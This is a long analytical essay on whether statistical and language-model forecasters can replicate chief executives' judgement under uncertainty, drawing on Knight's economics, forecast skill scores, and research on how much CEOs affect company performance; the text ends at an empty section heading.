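# Can statistical forecasting models replicate chief executives' judgement under uncertainty?

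## The claim about chief executives, and how it can be tested

A chief executive runs a company on behalf of its board and owners. Some of the work is administration, such as checking results against budget, allocating staff and enforcing rules. Some involves choices whose outcomes depend on things nobody yet knows, such as whether demand will last long enough to pay for a new factory. Psychologists and economists call making such choices judgement under uncertainty. Statistical forecasting models use past figures for sales, prices or output to estimate the next ones. Language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, can now also give forecasts in words.

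*AI Automates Routine Management and Raises the Value of Leadership* (Jourdan, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 600 chief executives in which 43% believed that AI could replace the chief executive's job. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that AI may one day do his job better than he can, and Sebastian Siemiatkowski of the payments company Klarna has argued that AI can do every job there, including his own, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

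The usual reply is that AI can do a chief executive's administrative work but cannot replace the executive's judgement. Fred Koury, an entrepreneur and investor, makes this argument in SBN Online's *Why AI can’t replace the maverick CEO*, a column for the heads of mid-sized companies. Koury describes a University of Cambridge simulation in which AI beat human chief executives on nearly every standard measure, including stock control, pricing and profit, but faltered when abrupt shocks made past data useless. Koury concludes that companies should leave the "business school" part of the job to algorithms, because the executive's value lies in anticipating what the data cannot reveal. Koury's example is Steve Jobs, who launched the iPhone in 2007 although it threatened the iPod, then Apple's main source of revenue. Koury thinks a data-driven AI would probably have marked the iPhone as a catastrophic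 risk.

Neither piece of evidence is strong. Koury gives no numbers for the simulation, so readers cannot tell how badly the AI did after the shocks or whether the humans did any better. Nobody asked an AI about the iPhone in 2007, and Koury chose Jobs as an example knowing that he had succeeded. A fair assessment of executives' foresight would also count those who overrode the data and ruined their companies.

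Strauss Zelnick, chief executive of the games publisher Take-Two, makes a more general argument. Zelnick told an audience in California that data sets are backward-looking while creativity is forward-looking, and that AI that seems forward-looking is only a predictive model, PC Gamer reported. Zelnick was talking about hit games, but the argument, if sound, would also apply to market turns. However, an executive's experience is also a record of the past, and Koury describes gut feeling as a synthesis of decades of experience. Executives and models both have to infer the future from the past, so if executives do it better, there must be a more specific reason. Perhaps they know things that nobody has written down.

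The investment banker Effron (2026), in *Humans Possess One Thing That A.I. Does Not*, describes a case of that sort. A board wanted to know how much to bid for a business, and an AI model produced a valuation that seemed low to Effron because the chief executives of the two companies had a fraught relationship. The seller refused the lower price and later accepted a higher one. Effron's prediction came true, but sellers often refuse first offers, and Effron's advantage came from knowing two people, which is different from being able to foresee a recession.

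### The argument in four steps

Put together, the defence runs like this:

1. The valuable part of a chief executive's job is judgement under uncertainty.
2. That judgement consists largely of predicting turns in the market.
3. Executives predict those turns better than models can.
4. So models cannot replace the valuable part of the job.

The first step has the most support among commentators. McKinsey's *Building leaders in the age of AI* lists making tough calls among the things generative AI cannot do. In *AI's biggest paradox comes down to what AI can't do*, the EY executive Teigland (2026) says that no algorithm can absorb judgement, and applies this to jobs in general, including the machine operator's. Teigland's example is a software rollout at the air-conditioning company Daikin, where AI helped to write and test code while employees oversaw exceptions and high-risk cases. That is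 a sensible division of labour, but it involves no forecasting. EY and McKinsey also both sell advice to executives.

Defenders of the chief executive disagree about step two, often without noticing. Koury accepts something close to it. Effron does not, and defines judgement as the ability to choose among competing values when a company cannot satisfy them all, as in deciding what culture it should have or what risks it should tolerate. Someone could be good at that and still be bad at predicting sales. Brady (2026), in *CEOs are still betting on the leadership trait AI can't replace*, is even further from step two, praising Wendell Weeks, the head of the glassmaker Corning, for an ability to inspire excellence and loyalty. The results of a forecasting contest would not be evidence for or against a defence of that kind.

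Jourdan's paper rates executive tasks by their exposure to AI. Financial and risk analysis, including forecasting, rates moderate to high, while strategy, motivation and crisis work rate low. If that is right, executives can increasingly hand over prediction, and their value lies elsewhere. The ratings are weak evidence, though. Seven AI systems scored a list of tasks, the researchers checked the scores against 45 interviews, and the paper describes the results as exploratory.

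Step three can be tested most directly with data. Koury supports it by arguing that an algorithm facing a real upheaval looks for a pattern that does not exist. This is close to what economists after Frank Knight call uncertainty, where the past is no guide to what may happen, in Amar Bhidé's view as reported by the business school IMD. "Better than models can" is a claim about every possible model, but a test can include only the models available at the time. One model that matched executives at predicting turns would therefore refute the step, while any number of failed models would leave it unproved, because the next one might succeed.

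Even if all three premises are true, they don't fully establish the conclusion. An executive might forecast better than the model, but by too little to justify the expense, or the executive and the model together might forecast better than either alone.

### What "replicate" can mean

People who ask whether a model can replicate an executive's judgement may have any of three tests in mind, and a model can pass one but fail another.

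The first is imitation, in which the model should give the answers the executive would have given, mistakes included. Some executives are already experimenting with digital replicas of their colleagues to rehearse difficult boardroom discussions, according to the head of the board-software company Diligent, interviewed in *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026). Such a replica is good if it raises the objections the colleague would raise, whether or not they are correct. Researchers have tried something similar with formulas fitted to a person's past judgements.

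In a test of accuracy, by contrast, the model and the executive forecast the same quantity, and someone compares both forecasts with what happened. The model may succeed even if its forecasts are quite unlike the executive's and the executive would think its method stupid.

The hardest test is whether the model makes decisions as good as the executive's. A decision depends on a forecast, but also on aims, costs and the chance of reversing course. An executive who puts the risk of a recession at 20% may still be right to hoard cash if a recession would bankrupt the company. Outcomes are also a poor guide, because nobody sees what the other choice would have produced. Effron describes a client that needed to sell part of its business. An AI-assisted analysis favoured selling a slow-growing unit, while Effron's judgement favoured selling a volatile, fast-growing one that fitted the company's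 mission less well. Effron admits it is too soon to know which was correct, and the client will never see the results of both sales.

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, appointed an AI board member called SKAI in 2025 and gave it a vote. Birchall writes that the fund's chief executive said SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting, while the country's financial regulator maintains that the appointment breaches national law. The appointment shows that a fund can give an AI system a vote, but it is not evidence that SKAI's votes were wise.

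The four-step argument shifts from one of these meanings to another. Step three is about accuracy, but step four is about doing the job, which includes deciding. Part of the conclusion could still hold even if a model matched every executive's forecasts. There is also a legal defence that does not depend on foresight. One fund-services manager whom Birchall quotes points out that the law cannot hold a bot personally responsible.

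### Three kinds of model

The word "model" covers tools that differ a great deal in what they know.

A baseline is a forecast from a simple fixed rule, used as the standard that a person or a complex model must beat. The most common is the no-change forecast, which predicts that the next value will equal the last one. Another repeats the figure from the same quarter a year earlier. Baselines are useful because their rules are not fitted to data, so a forecaster who cannot beat one seems to have added nothing to the latest published number.

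Analysts estimate the parameters of statistical models from past data. Exponential smoothing averages past values, giving recent ones more weight. An ARIMA model (autoregressive integrated moving average) predicts the next value from earlier values and earlier forecast errors. A Markov switching model, designed to capture turning points, represents the economy as moving between states such as growth and contraction, and estimates the probability of each. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, review these and dozens of other methods, including neural networks. They note that exponential smoothing and other simple methods are robust and less prone than complex ones to overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in the past data for lasting patterns. The best entries in the M4 Competition, a large public contest between forecasting methods, combined forecasts from several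 methods.

Language models take questions in ordinary words and can draw on news and reports as well as figures, so Zelnick's remark about backward-looking data sets applies less well to them than to a smoothing formula. They have improved quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, compares them with people chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment, which employs many of those people, replied with *Not So Fast*. Its main objection is that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving.

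A live contest avoids that objection. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters from the forecasting platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been about 20 points. However, the humans in these contests were selected for forecasting skill and were not running companies. The results show how strong language models have become as forecasters, but not how executives would have scored.

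### Scoring a forecaster

A forecast's error is the forecast minus the outcome. Researchers usually square each error, so that misses in opposite directions cannot cancel out and large misses count for more: an error of 4 scores 16, and an error of 2 scores only 4. The average of these squares is the mean squared error. To judge whether a given figure is good or bad, they compare it with a baseline's:

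skill score = 1 − (forecaster's mean squared error ÷ baseline's mean squared error)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, a forecaster level with the baseline scores 0, and one who does worse than the baseline scores below zero.

Suppose a company's sales start at 100 and are 102, 105, 103 and 108 over the next four quarters. Before each quarter, an executive who knows the latest figure forecasts the next one. The no-change forecast repeats the latest figure.

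| Quarter | Sales | Executive | Error | Squared error | No-change | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 106 | +4 | 16 | 100 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 105 | 108 | +3 | 9 | 102 | −3 | 9 |
| 3 | 103 | 107 | +4 | 16 | 105 | +2 | 4 |
| 4 | 108 | 110 | +2 | 4 | 103 | −5 | 25 |
| Sum | | | +13 | 45 | | −8 | 42 |

The executive's skill score is 1 − 45/42, or about −0.07. (Both sums cover four quarters, so averages would give the same score.) By this measure, the executive did slightly worse than a rule that uses only last quarter's sales. The rule therefore more than replicates the executive in the accuracy sense, but not in the imitation sense, since its forecasts are 6, 6, 2 and 7 below the executive's.

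Yet the executive plainly knows something. All four errors are positive and nearly the same size. Their average, 3.25, is the executive's bias, meaning a steady tendency to predict too much or too little. Subtracting 3.25 from every forecast shrinks the errors to 0.75, −0.25, 0.75 and −1.25, whose squares sum to 2.75. The same correction helps the no-change forecast much less, since removing its average error of −2 only lowers its sum from 42 to 26. So losing to a baseline does not show that a forecaster knows nothing, because an optimist can have a good sense of the ups and downs and still lose.

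The correction uses hindsight, because nobody could have known the figure of 3.25 until the fourth quarter was over. The company could instead have subtracted, each quarter, the average of the errors up to then. The first forecast would stay at 106, and the later ones would become 104, 103.5 and about 106.3. The squared errors would then sum to about 20, less than half of the baseline's 42. Most of that 20 comes from the first quarter, when there were no earlier errors to average. The improvement depends on the bias holding steady, though, and an executive's optimism may well change just when the market does.

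The example also shows why average error is a weak test of the skill that Koury has in mind. A turning point is the date at which growth becomes decline or decline becomes growth, as at the start or end of a recession. The no-change forecast cannot predict one, since it never predicts any change. In the third quarter, the only one in which sales fell, the executive forecast 107 when the latest figure was 105, and so predicted growth. Correcting that forecast for bias, with or without hindsight, turns it into a prediction of a fall. One soft quarter is not a recession, but average error is a weak test there too, because turning points are rare and a forecaster can do well on average while missing every one. Someone who predicts a recession every year will never miss one, so a proper test has to count false alarms as well as misses.

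Many executives also state how sure they are, and calibration is how well that confidence matches results. If an executive is well calibrated, about eight outcomes in ten should fall inside their 80% ranges. If the executive in the example had given 80% ranges of 2.5 on either side of each forecast, only the last outcome would have fallen inside. The familiar cause of poor calibration is ranges that are too narrow, which researchers call over-precision. In this example the ranges were wide enough, but the executive's bias put them in the wrong place.

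### Whose forecasts researchers have

Scoring anyone this way requires numerical forecasts with dates attached, and chief executives of large companies have left few. Most of the data come from chief finance officers, small-business owners, and planners who forecast demand for individual products. The results apply to chief executives to varying degrees. A finance chief sees much the same figures as the chief executive and often prepares the forecasts the chief executive uses. A small-business owner makes the final decisions, as a chief executive does, but usually without a staff of analysts. A planner may forecast one product a few weeks ahead and never have to decide whether the company should stop making it, so a formula that forecasts better than a planner is weak evidence about a decision like making the iPhone. Companies do publish earnings forecasts with the chief executive's backing,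 but whole departments compile them, and companies have reasons to announce numbers they expect to beat.

A defender of chief executives can fairly object that hardly any of these people are chief executives. But almost nobody has scored chief executives' forecasts, so if only those forecasts count, there is almost no direct evidence for step three either.

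## Whether judgement under uncertainty is a kind of forecasting

Step two of the defence is that an executive's judgement consists largely of predicting turns in the market. Economists have long linked running a business with facing an unknown future, an idea best known from the work of the American economist Frank Knight. But Knight's theory only partly supports step two, and other economists have described business people who succeed without forecasting the economy at all.

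### Knight on risk, uncertainty and profit

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight set out to explain why competition does not eliminate every company's profit. Owners agree on wages, rents and the price of materials before they sell the product. If everyone could foresee the selling price, rival owners would bid up these costs until no profit remained. Profits and losses therefore exist because people know the future imperfectly.

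Knight called an unknown a risk if its odds can be measured, either by calculation, as with a fair die, or by counting past cases, as when an insurer counts fires among similar houses. A company that ships thousands of crates cannot tell which ones will break, but if about 2% usually do, it can add the breakages to its costs, and so can its rivals. Knight kept the word "uncertainty" for situations where neither method works. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer can work out many of the figures, but the conclusion is still an estimate, and nobody can compute the chance that it is wrong because there are too few similar cases to count. No insurer can cover the danger of a bad estimate, so the owner bears it, and profit is the return for bearing that danger.

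Knight wrote that a producer has to estimate both how much people will want the goods and how production will turn out. This is a kind of forecasting, but it concerns demand for one company's goods, which can grow in a recession and collapse in a boom. Foresight is also only one of the abilities Knight listed. People differ in how well they plan for the situation they expect, how well they carry out the plan, how much they like taking chances, and how confident they are. He thought their confidence had little to do with how good their judgement was. By that list, an executive with average foresight could still beat rivals by planning and acting better.

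Knight's chapter on salaried managers is more awkward for the defence, since most chief executives of large companies are salaried managers. He compared the hired head of a company to a machine operator. Nobody can say exactly which irregularities the operator will meet, but a supervisor has judged the operator able to deal with them, and the company pays the operator a fixed wage to do so. In the same way, the owners or their directors have judged the head able to run the business. Knight therefore called the head's work a "routine" task of exercising best judgement. He thought the responsible decision was the appointment, and wrote that "business judgment is chiefly judgment of men."

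The comparison fits less well now that many chief executives hold large blocks of shares and so bear some of the uncertainty. Knight also thought that machines took over only those routine operations that had become uniform. But in his theory shareholders receive the reward for bearing uncertainty, and the board's main problem is to estimate how good somebody's judgement is. A board considering a model for the job would face the same problem.

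### Innovators and alert traders

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter defined entrepreneurs differently. In *The Theory of Economic Development*, published in German before the First World War, they are people who put new combinations into practice, such as a new product, method of production or market. Whoever supplied the money bears any loss. Schumpeter's entrepreneurs cause the business cycle, so they do not need to predict it. In his account, booms begin when innovations arrive in clusters, and recessions follow while the rest of the economy adjusts.

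Koury's example of the iPhone fits Schumpeter's theory better than it fits step two. Apple put the phone on sale in June 2007, and a US recession began that December. The phone sold well through the recession, whether or not Jobs saw it coming. Jobs did have to predict correctly that people would want the phone, but that is not a prediction about a turning point.

Israel Kirzner, in *Competition and Entrepreneurship* (1973), described a more modest ability, which he called alertness to opportunities that others have overlooked. In the simplest case, an entrepreneur sees that a good sells for less in one place than buyers are paying in another, and trades on the difference. Both prices already exist, so there is nothing to forecast. Kirzner later extended the idea to opportunities that stretch over time, such as buying land that will be worth more in ten years. There the entrepreneur does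 have to be right about the future, but only about one price.

### One forecast, two right decisions

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, separate forecasting from judgement. In *Prediction Machines* (2018) they treat AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. Prediction supplies missing information, such as how likely each outcome is. They use "judgement" narrowly, to mean working out how much each outcome is worth. A decision needs both, so they argue that judgement becomes more valuable as prediction gets cheaper.

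Knight's factory can illustrate the difference. Suppose two companies could each build the same new plant, and both executives accept the same forecast that demand has a 60% chance of holding up and a 40% chance of falling. If demand holds up, the plant gains €50 million. If it falls, the plant loses €40 million. Executive A runs a large group that could absorb the loss. Executive B runs a family company, and the loss would force the family to sell it, which they consider as bad as losing another €60 million.

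| | If demand holds | If demand falls | Average result of building | Building pays if the chance that demand holds is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive A | +50 | −40 | +14 | 44% |
| Executive B | +50 | −100 | −10 | 67% |

Company A should build the plant and company B should not, and neither decision is a mistake. In general, a plant that would gain G or lose L is worth building when the chance of the gain is greater than L ÷ (G + L). The chance comes from the forecast, while G and L depend on the company's circumstances and values. A better forecast matters only if it moves the chance across the company's threshold. Here, a revision from 60% to 65%, or down to 50%, would change neither decision.

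Knight would have objected that nobody can compute the 60%. But he thought that business people form such estimates anyway, and that in a single decision they treat an estimate like known odds. The arithmetic is the same whether the probability comes from a hunch or a statistic, although the result is only as reliable as that probability.

In this example, someone who knew future demand for certain would build only in the good case, for an average gain of €30 million. That knowledge would be worth €16 million to A, who otherwise averages €14 million, and the full €30 million to B, who otherwise does nothing. Executives who really could foresee market turns would therefore be worth a great deal, but the example shows that an executive without special foresight can still contribute something.

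It is less clear how much of that contribution models could not replicate. No sales record contains the family's €60 million, so somebody has to learn the figure by talking to the family. Once B has it, though, a spreadsheet can do the rest. Knight held that a business has only one end, to make money, and that every decision inside it concerns means, which would leave executives even less to contribute. If he was right, Effron's cases of competing values do not exist.

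### Acting on a theory

Some strategy scholars reject the view that data produce predictions, which then guide decisions. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) dispute Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's claim that prediction is at the heart of decisions under uncertainty. They argue that people act on theories that past data do not yet support, and then produce the supporting data.

Felin and Holweg's main example is the Wright brothers. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly, and concluded that humans never would. Inventors had failed for centuries. In 1903, after Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a crowd, the New York Times guessed that powered flight would take between one million and ten million years. They say that anyone who weighed this evidence in the usual way would have given up. Wilbur Wright, who had described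 himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible", persisted. He and his brother studied why earlier machines had failed, and divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. They then built a wind tunnel to test wing shapes, and found that some of the lift figures they had taken from the German pioneer Otto Lilienthal were too high.

Felin and Holweg conclude that AI, which fits its predictions to existing data, cannot replicate chief executives' judgement under uncertainty. They accept that prediction works well for routine decisions and that executives might use AI to test their ideas about rare ones. But they think the most valuable strategies are those that data would not have suggested to anybody else.

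Felin and Holweg admit that they picked an example that ended well. Lilienthal and Langley also believed in flight, and Lilienthal died attempting it, so belief alone did not set the Wrights apart. The Wrights were better at testing, which depends heavily on data. Felin and Holweg also concede that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is deluded or ahead of its time, which a board needs to know when its chief executive wants to bet the company on one. *Theory-Based Decisions*, an introduction to this school of thought, cites randomised trials as strong support for it. Those trials compare entrepreneurs with other entrepreneurs, so they can show that having a theory helps people but not that people do better than machines.

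The claim that AI is confined to past data is also open to dispute. In *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, Hunter asked the language model Claude 3 Sonnet whether an ordinary table is conscious, and it answered no. Hunter then told it to act as a creative scientist who develops theories to justify unexpected phenomena, and asked again. Hunter takes the exchange as proof that a prompt can give a model beliefs that go beyond the data. This reply is weak because Felin and Holweg measure the strength of a belief by readiness to act on it, and the model only had to write a few sentences. A stronger objection is that their argument describes the language models of early 2024, which they present as predictors of the next word. A system that can run an experiment and revise its plan after seeing the result also produces new data. Felin and Holweg leave room for this when they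 write that AI cannot mimic human causal reasoning "at least presently".

The argument does not support step two, because Felin and Holweg defend human decision makers by denying that the important decisions are mainly predictions. The Wrights made the first flight happen rather than foreseeing its date, but a chief executive cannot make a recession end.

### Can AI compute such futures?

In *Are the Futures Computable?* (Academy of Management Review), Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025) ask how far AI can cope with Knightian uncertainty, which they divide into four linked problems. A company launching a product may not know all the facts that matter. Even with all the facts, the result of its action may not be settled yet. Somebody may invent a thing that nobody had imagined, and rivals will react to the launch and then to one another's reactions. They conclude that parts of this uncertainty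 are computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation can reach the answer faster than events do, and that this limits what AI can do for entrepreneurs.

If they are right, the same limit would apply to executives, unless a human mind can reach the answer without working it out. Three of the same researchers, Townsend, Hunt and Rady, describe Knight's subject in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning* as including the limits of what entrepreneurs can know. An executive can still act sensibly when the future is unknowable, for instance by holding more cash or building the plant in stages, but these are ways to manage without foresight, so they are no evidence that the executive has any.

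Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty*, replied in the same journal that the concept itself needs revising. Weiser and von Krogh, in *Artificial intelligence and radical uncertainty*, take a more practical approach, arguing that AI can help people decide under deep uncertainty by scanning for changes, proposing alternatives and modelling scenarios. They offer a framework for dividing the work but do not test whether it improves decisions. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), which introduces a special issue of Strategy Science, rates current models close to seasoned professionals at producing and assessing strategic proposals, especially for new ventures, but still counts causal reasoning among AI's significant limitations.

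### Scoring the claim to foresight

Defenders who say that executives foresee market turns may mean that an executive can say in autumn that demand will fall in spring. That is a dated prediction, which anyone can score against a model's. If executives cannot make such predictions, they may still be good at weighing values, as Effron thinks, or at testing theories, as the Wrights were. But the defenders must then give up the claim that executives foresee turns, and step two with it.

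Executives may act on foresight they cannot put into words. Knight thought that most business judgement was like this, and as unconscious as remembering a name. An outsider could then try to infer the prediction from the action, but actions are ambiguous. If Executive A decides against the plant, A may think that the chance of demand holding is below 44%, or may privately fear a loss much greater than €40 million. The only way to find out is to have A write down the probability beforehand, which most people can do even for a hunch.

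The best reply is that some judgements shape the outcome they concern. An executive who predicts that a new plant will be full can cut prices and hire salespeople to fill it. Knight observed that anyone who acts has to infer what would happen without the action and what difference the action will make, and only the first is an ordinary forecast. A simple comparison with a model is therefore unfair to both sides. The executive's forecast gets credit for the executive's actions, while a model that predicted a half-empty plant may have been right about what would have happened without them. This is a problem for any contest to forecast a company's own sales or earnings.

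The problem of judgements shaping their own outcomes is much less serious for market turns, because hardly any company is big enough to start or prevent a recession. Judgements that do shape their outcomes also tend to produce predictions that can be tested along the way. The Wrights could use their theory to predict how much lift a wing would produce at a given angle, and they tested those predictions in a wind tunnel. Similarly, an executive with a theory about customers can usually say what a trial in one city should show.

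Executives also make some judgements only once, and nobody can calculate a success rate from a single merger. Knight's answer was that unrelated judgements by the same person can form a group in which the errors partly cancel out. He noticed that underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, would insure against almost anything, including the postponement of a coronation, and that if they were competent and cautious, the premiums covered the losses. Forecasting tournaments rely on the same principle when they average people's scores over many unrelated questions.

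Chief executives make too few big decisions for their records to separate skill from luck. Suppose one makes 20 in a career and gets 12 right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in four. Knight made the same point when he wrote that such judgements form a measurable pattern only after the fact, and that working lives are short. So neither critics nor admirers can prove whether a particular executive has special judgement, but the burden of proof is on the admirers because they are asking the board to pay for it.

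Researchers can get further by pooling decisions across companies. In *The Role of Predictions in Acquisition Decision Making*, Qu, Kumar and Tong (2026) did this for acquisitions, which each look unique to the people making them. They trained models on 10,590 deals made by listed American companies up to 2012, then used them to predict how the stock market would react to 2,647 later deals. On average, the deals managers chose had better predicted reactions than deals put together at random, so the managers did better than chance on this measure. The researchers calculated that managers could have done better still by dropping the deals with negative predictions. However, investors' reactions when a deal is announced may be wrong about how the merged company will fare, and no company actually used the models to choose its deals. Still, the study shows that a model can add information even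 to choices that Knight would have called uncertain.

Market turns are easier to study than acquisitions because a recession reaches thousands of companies at about the same time. Researchers can ask all their executives the same question on the same date, and ask a model too. According to *Can AI Do Strategy?*, AI will enter strategy where its performance is most measurable, not where the work needs the deepest reasoning. If so, people who defend a chief executive's value by pointing to the ability to predict market turns are relying on one of the parts of the job that companies will find easiest to hand over.

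## How much chief executives matter, and how much of it is luck

The first step of the defence is that the valuable part of a chief executive's job is judgement under uncertainty. This assumes that chief executives make a large difference to their companies. If the difference is tiny, it hardly matters which part of the job produces it. Researchers have argued about its size since 1972, when the sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor tried to measure it.

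### Dividing up the differences between companies

The usual measure of performance is return on assets, a company's yearly profit divided by the value of everything it owns. Researchers collect this figure for thousands of companies over many years, then calculate how much of the variation they can explain by the year, the industry, the company and, last, the chief executive. The extra share explained by the chief executive is the CEO effect. Diamond (2026), in a book extract in Fortune, compares the technique to using the records of thousands of people to work out how sex, age and nutrition each affect height.

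Suppose companies in one industry earn 5% a year on average. One of them averaged 8% a year over twenty years, with 6% in its first chief executive's ten years and 10% in the second's. The industry step accounts for the 5% and the company step for the extra three points. The last step attributes minus two points to the first chief executive and plus two to the second. It doesn't explain the ups and downs within each tenure.

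The estimated CEO effect depends heavily on the order in which factors enter the analysis. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, got 18.0% when they entered the chief executive last and 52.8% when they entered the chief executive first. Researchers cannot tell from the data whether a company did well because of its chief executives or the chief executives did well because of the company, so most take the cautious approach and enter the chief executive last. In the results that Quigley and Graffin cite as typical, the year explained 3.6% of the variation, the industry 11.8%, the company 19.1% and the chief executive 13.4%. The other 52.1% was unexplained.

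### Fitza's random numbers

In the example, the second chief executive gets the credit for everything that happened in those ten years, including, say, a rival's bankruptcy. In 2014 the management scholar Markus Fitza tested how much this matters. He first analysed real American companies and got a CEO effect of 17.7%. He then replaced every company's return on assets with a random number, so that chief executives could have no effect, and repeated the analysis 100 times. The average CEO effect was still 13.3%. Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% of the variation was clearly the work of chief executives. Carrier Management (2015), an insurance trade magazine, reported that chance could account for over 70% of the effect in earlier studies.

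Arithmetic explains most of Fitza's 13.3%. Even if chief executives decided by tossing coins, their average results would differ, and the method would attribute the differences to them. Quigley and Graffin repeated the test on 20,348 yearly results from 1,399 companies with 3,627 chief executives. After the company averages, the chief executives add 3,627 − 1,399 = 2,228 adjustable numbers to the model. If the results were pure noise, these numbers would on average "explain" 2,228 ÷ 20,348 of the variation, or about 11%. Quigley and Graffin's simulation gave 11.0%. Their figure is lower than Fitza's mainly because they left out chief executives who served a single year, whose one result the method fits perfectly.

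They argue that Fitza subtracted too much for chance. His random data were all noise, but they say real profits are only about half noise, so chance should add closer to 6 points than 11 to the real CEO effect. A standard correction for this kind of overfitting cut their estimate from 18.0% to 13.0%, and the estimate from random data to zero. Their multilevel model, which groups chief executives within companies and companies within industries, gave 21.8% for the real data and 0.1% for the random data.

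In Quigley and Graffin's data, a CEO effect of 21.8% of the variation in returns means that a chief executive who is better than about five in six others would earn 3.7 percentage points more on the company's assets than an average one. The average company earned 4.6%. Even Fitza's low figure of 3.9% would mean a difference of about 1.6 points, or roughly $160 million a year for a company with $10 billion in assets. That would still justify paying a lot for the right person, if a board could tell who that was.

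### Luck that lasts

Fitza's random numbers changed every year, but real luck can last as long as a chief executive's tenure. Quigley and Graffin accept that their method does not deal with lasting luck. Mary Barra took over General Motors just as the company had to recall cars with faulty ignition switches, and their method would count the cost against her. Quigley and Graffin reply that such accidents hide good and bad performance as often as they exaggerate it, and so should cancel out over many chief executives. They would cancel out in an average, but the CEO effect measures spread, and luck unrelated to ability widens the spread. If two chief executives' ability is worth +2 and −2 points, and luck adds or subtracts 3 points at random, the average squared difference from normal rises from 4 to 13, and the method attributes all 13 to the chief executives.

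Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, argued that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whatever the method. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, avoided such assumptions by shuffling the order in which each company's chief executives had served, while keeping the company's results and each executive's length of tenure unchanged. If leaders matter, the true dates should fit the results better than the shuffled ones. For large American companies from 1970 on, the true dates explained 13.6% of the variation in return on assets and the shuffled dates 14.7%. Only one of nine outcomes, cash holdings, showed a statistically significant effect, and nine such tests would give at least one false positive more than a third of the time even if chief executives had no effect. Sports coaches, by contrast, clearly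 mattered in every sport Berry and Fowler examined.

The test can miss an effect of 5%. It also compares chief executives only with one another, so if boards hire people who are all equally good, the effect will be zero even if a randomly chosen person would do much worse. Any estimate of the CEO effect is therefore of limited use to a board considering a model, because the board needs to know how the model compares with its executives, not how executives compare with each other.

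The estimates still range widely. Hambrick and Quigley (2014) put the effect at about 38% by judging chief executives against what they inherited and how their industry was doing at the time. Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023), in *The “CEO in context” technique revisited*, also got a high figure when they applied the same technique to a much larger American sample. But Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023), in *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, allowed for the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs and found that these large effects are spurious. They also rejected the view that the effect is almost all chance. The meta-analysis by Wang, Holmes and colleagues, *Do CEOs Matter to Firm Strategic Actions and Firm Performance?*, combines 308 studies, but these relate chief executives' characteristics to strategy and results and do not estimate the CEO effect.

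A board choosing a chief executive cares about future performance. Shimao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens*, therefore trained models on part of a dataset covering 1,245 companies over 20 years and tested them on the rest. Adding information about the chief executive to information about the company did not substantially improve accuracy. One research team replied, in a talk called *Contextualized CEO Effect* at the business school CEIBS, that this information was too crude. When they gave neural networks written biographies and descriptions of the companies, the share of performance that the networks could predict rose by 3.54 percentage points. The gain was larger when the economy was uncertain, which fits step one better than any other result in this literature. However, the text may partly reflect which companies attract which people.

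The chief executive of a large listed company probably affects its results, but by less than the 15% or so that was long the usual estimate.

### When the chief executive is in hospital

Illness is close to a natural experiment because it removes a chief executive for reasons mostly unrelated to the business. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched the hospital records of Danish chief executives with the accounts of 12,753 companies from 1996 to 2012. They compared each company with itself under the same chief executive, so differences in ability between executives could not affect the result. A ten-day hospital stay lowered operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average. The true absence is longer than the hospital stay, as Danish employees who spend four to six days in hospital miss 39 working days that year, compared with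 seven for those who are not hospitalised.

The researchers repeated the analysis with illnesses that doctors do not link to stress, because a failing company might make its chief executive ill. They also repeated it with only the deadliest diseases, because a chief executive might put off less urgent treatment until business is slow. The results held both times. The loss was about half as large when other senior managers went to hospital. In a press release before the paper came out, INSEAD (2020), Bennedsen's business school, gave a loss of a full percentage point for stays of ten days or more, but the published estimate of 0.5 percentage points is safer.

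This is the best evidence that chief executives matter, but it comes mostly from fairly small companies. In a 2012 draft of the study, *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss*, average yearly sales were about $25 million, and the head of a company that size may also be its best salesperson. The losses were larger in family firms and in firms with no board, where there may be nobody else to make decisions. A company replacing its chief executive with a model would also have time to prepare, unlike one whose chief executive has had a heart attack.

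Profits fell in the year a chief executive was hospitalised, but this looks more like the effect of cancelled meetings and delayed decisions than of lost foresight. A chief executive in hospital can still have an opinion about whether a recession is coming, and a worse forecast made in March would rarely hurt profits by December. Profits fell more in fast-growing companies, where foresight should matter more, but so should energy or a talent for hiring.

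### What chief executives do all day

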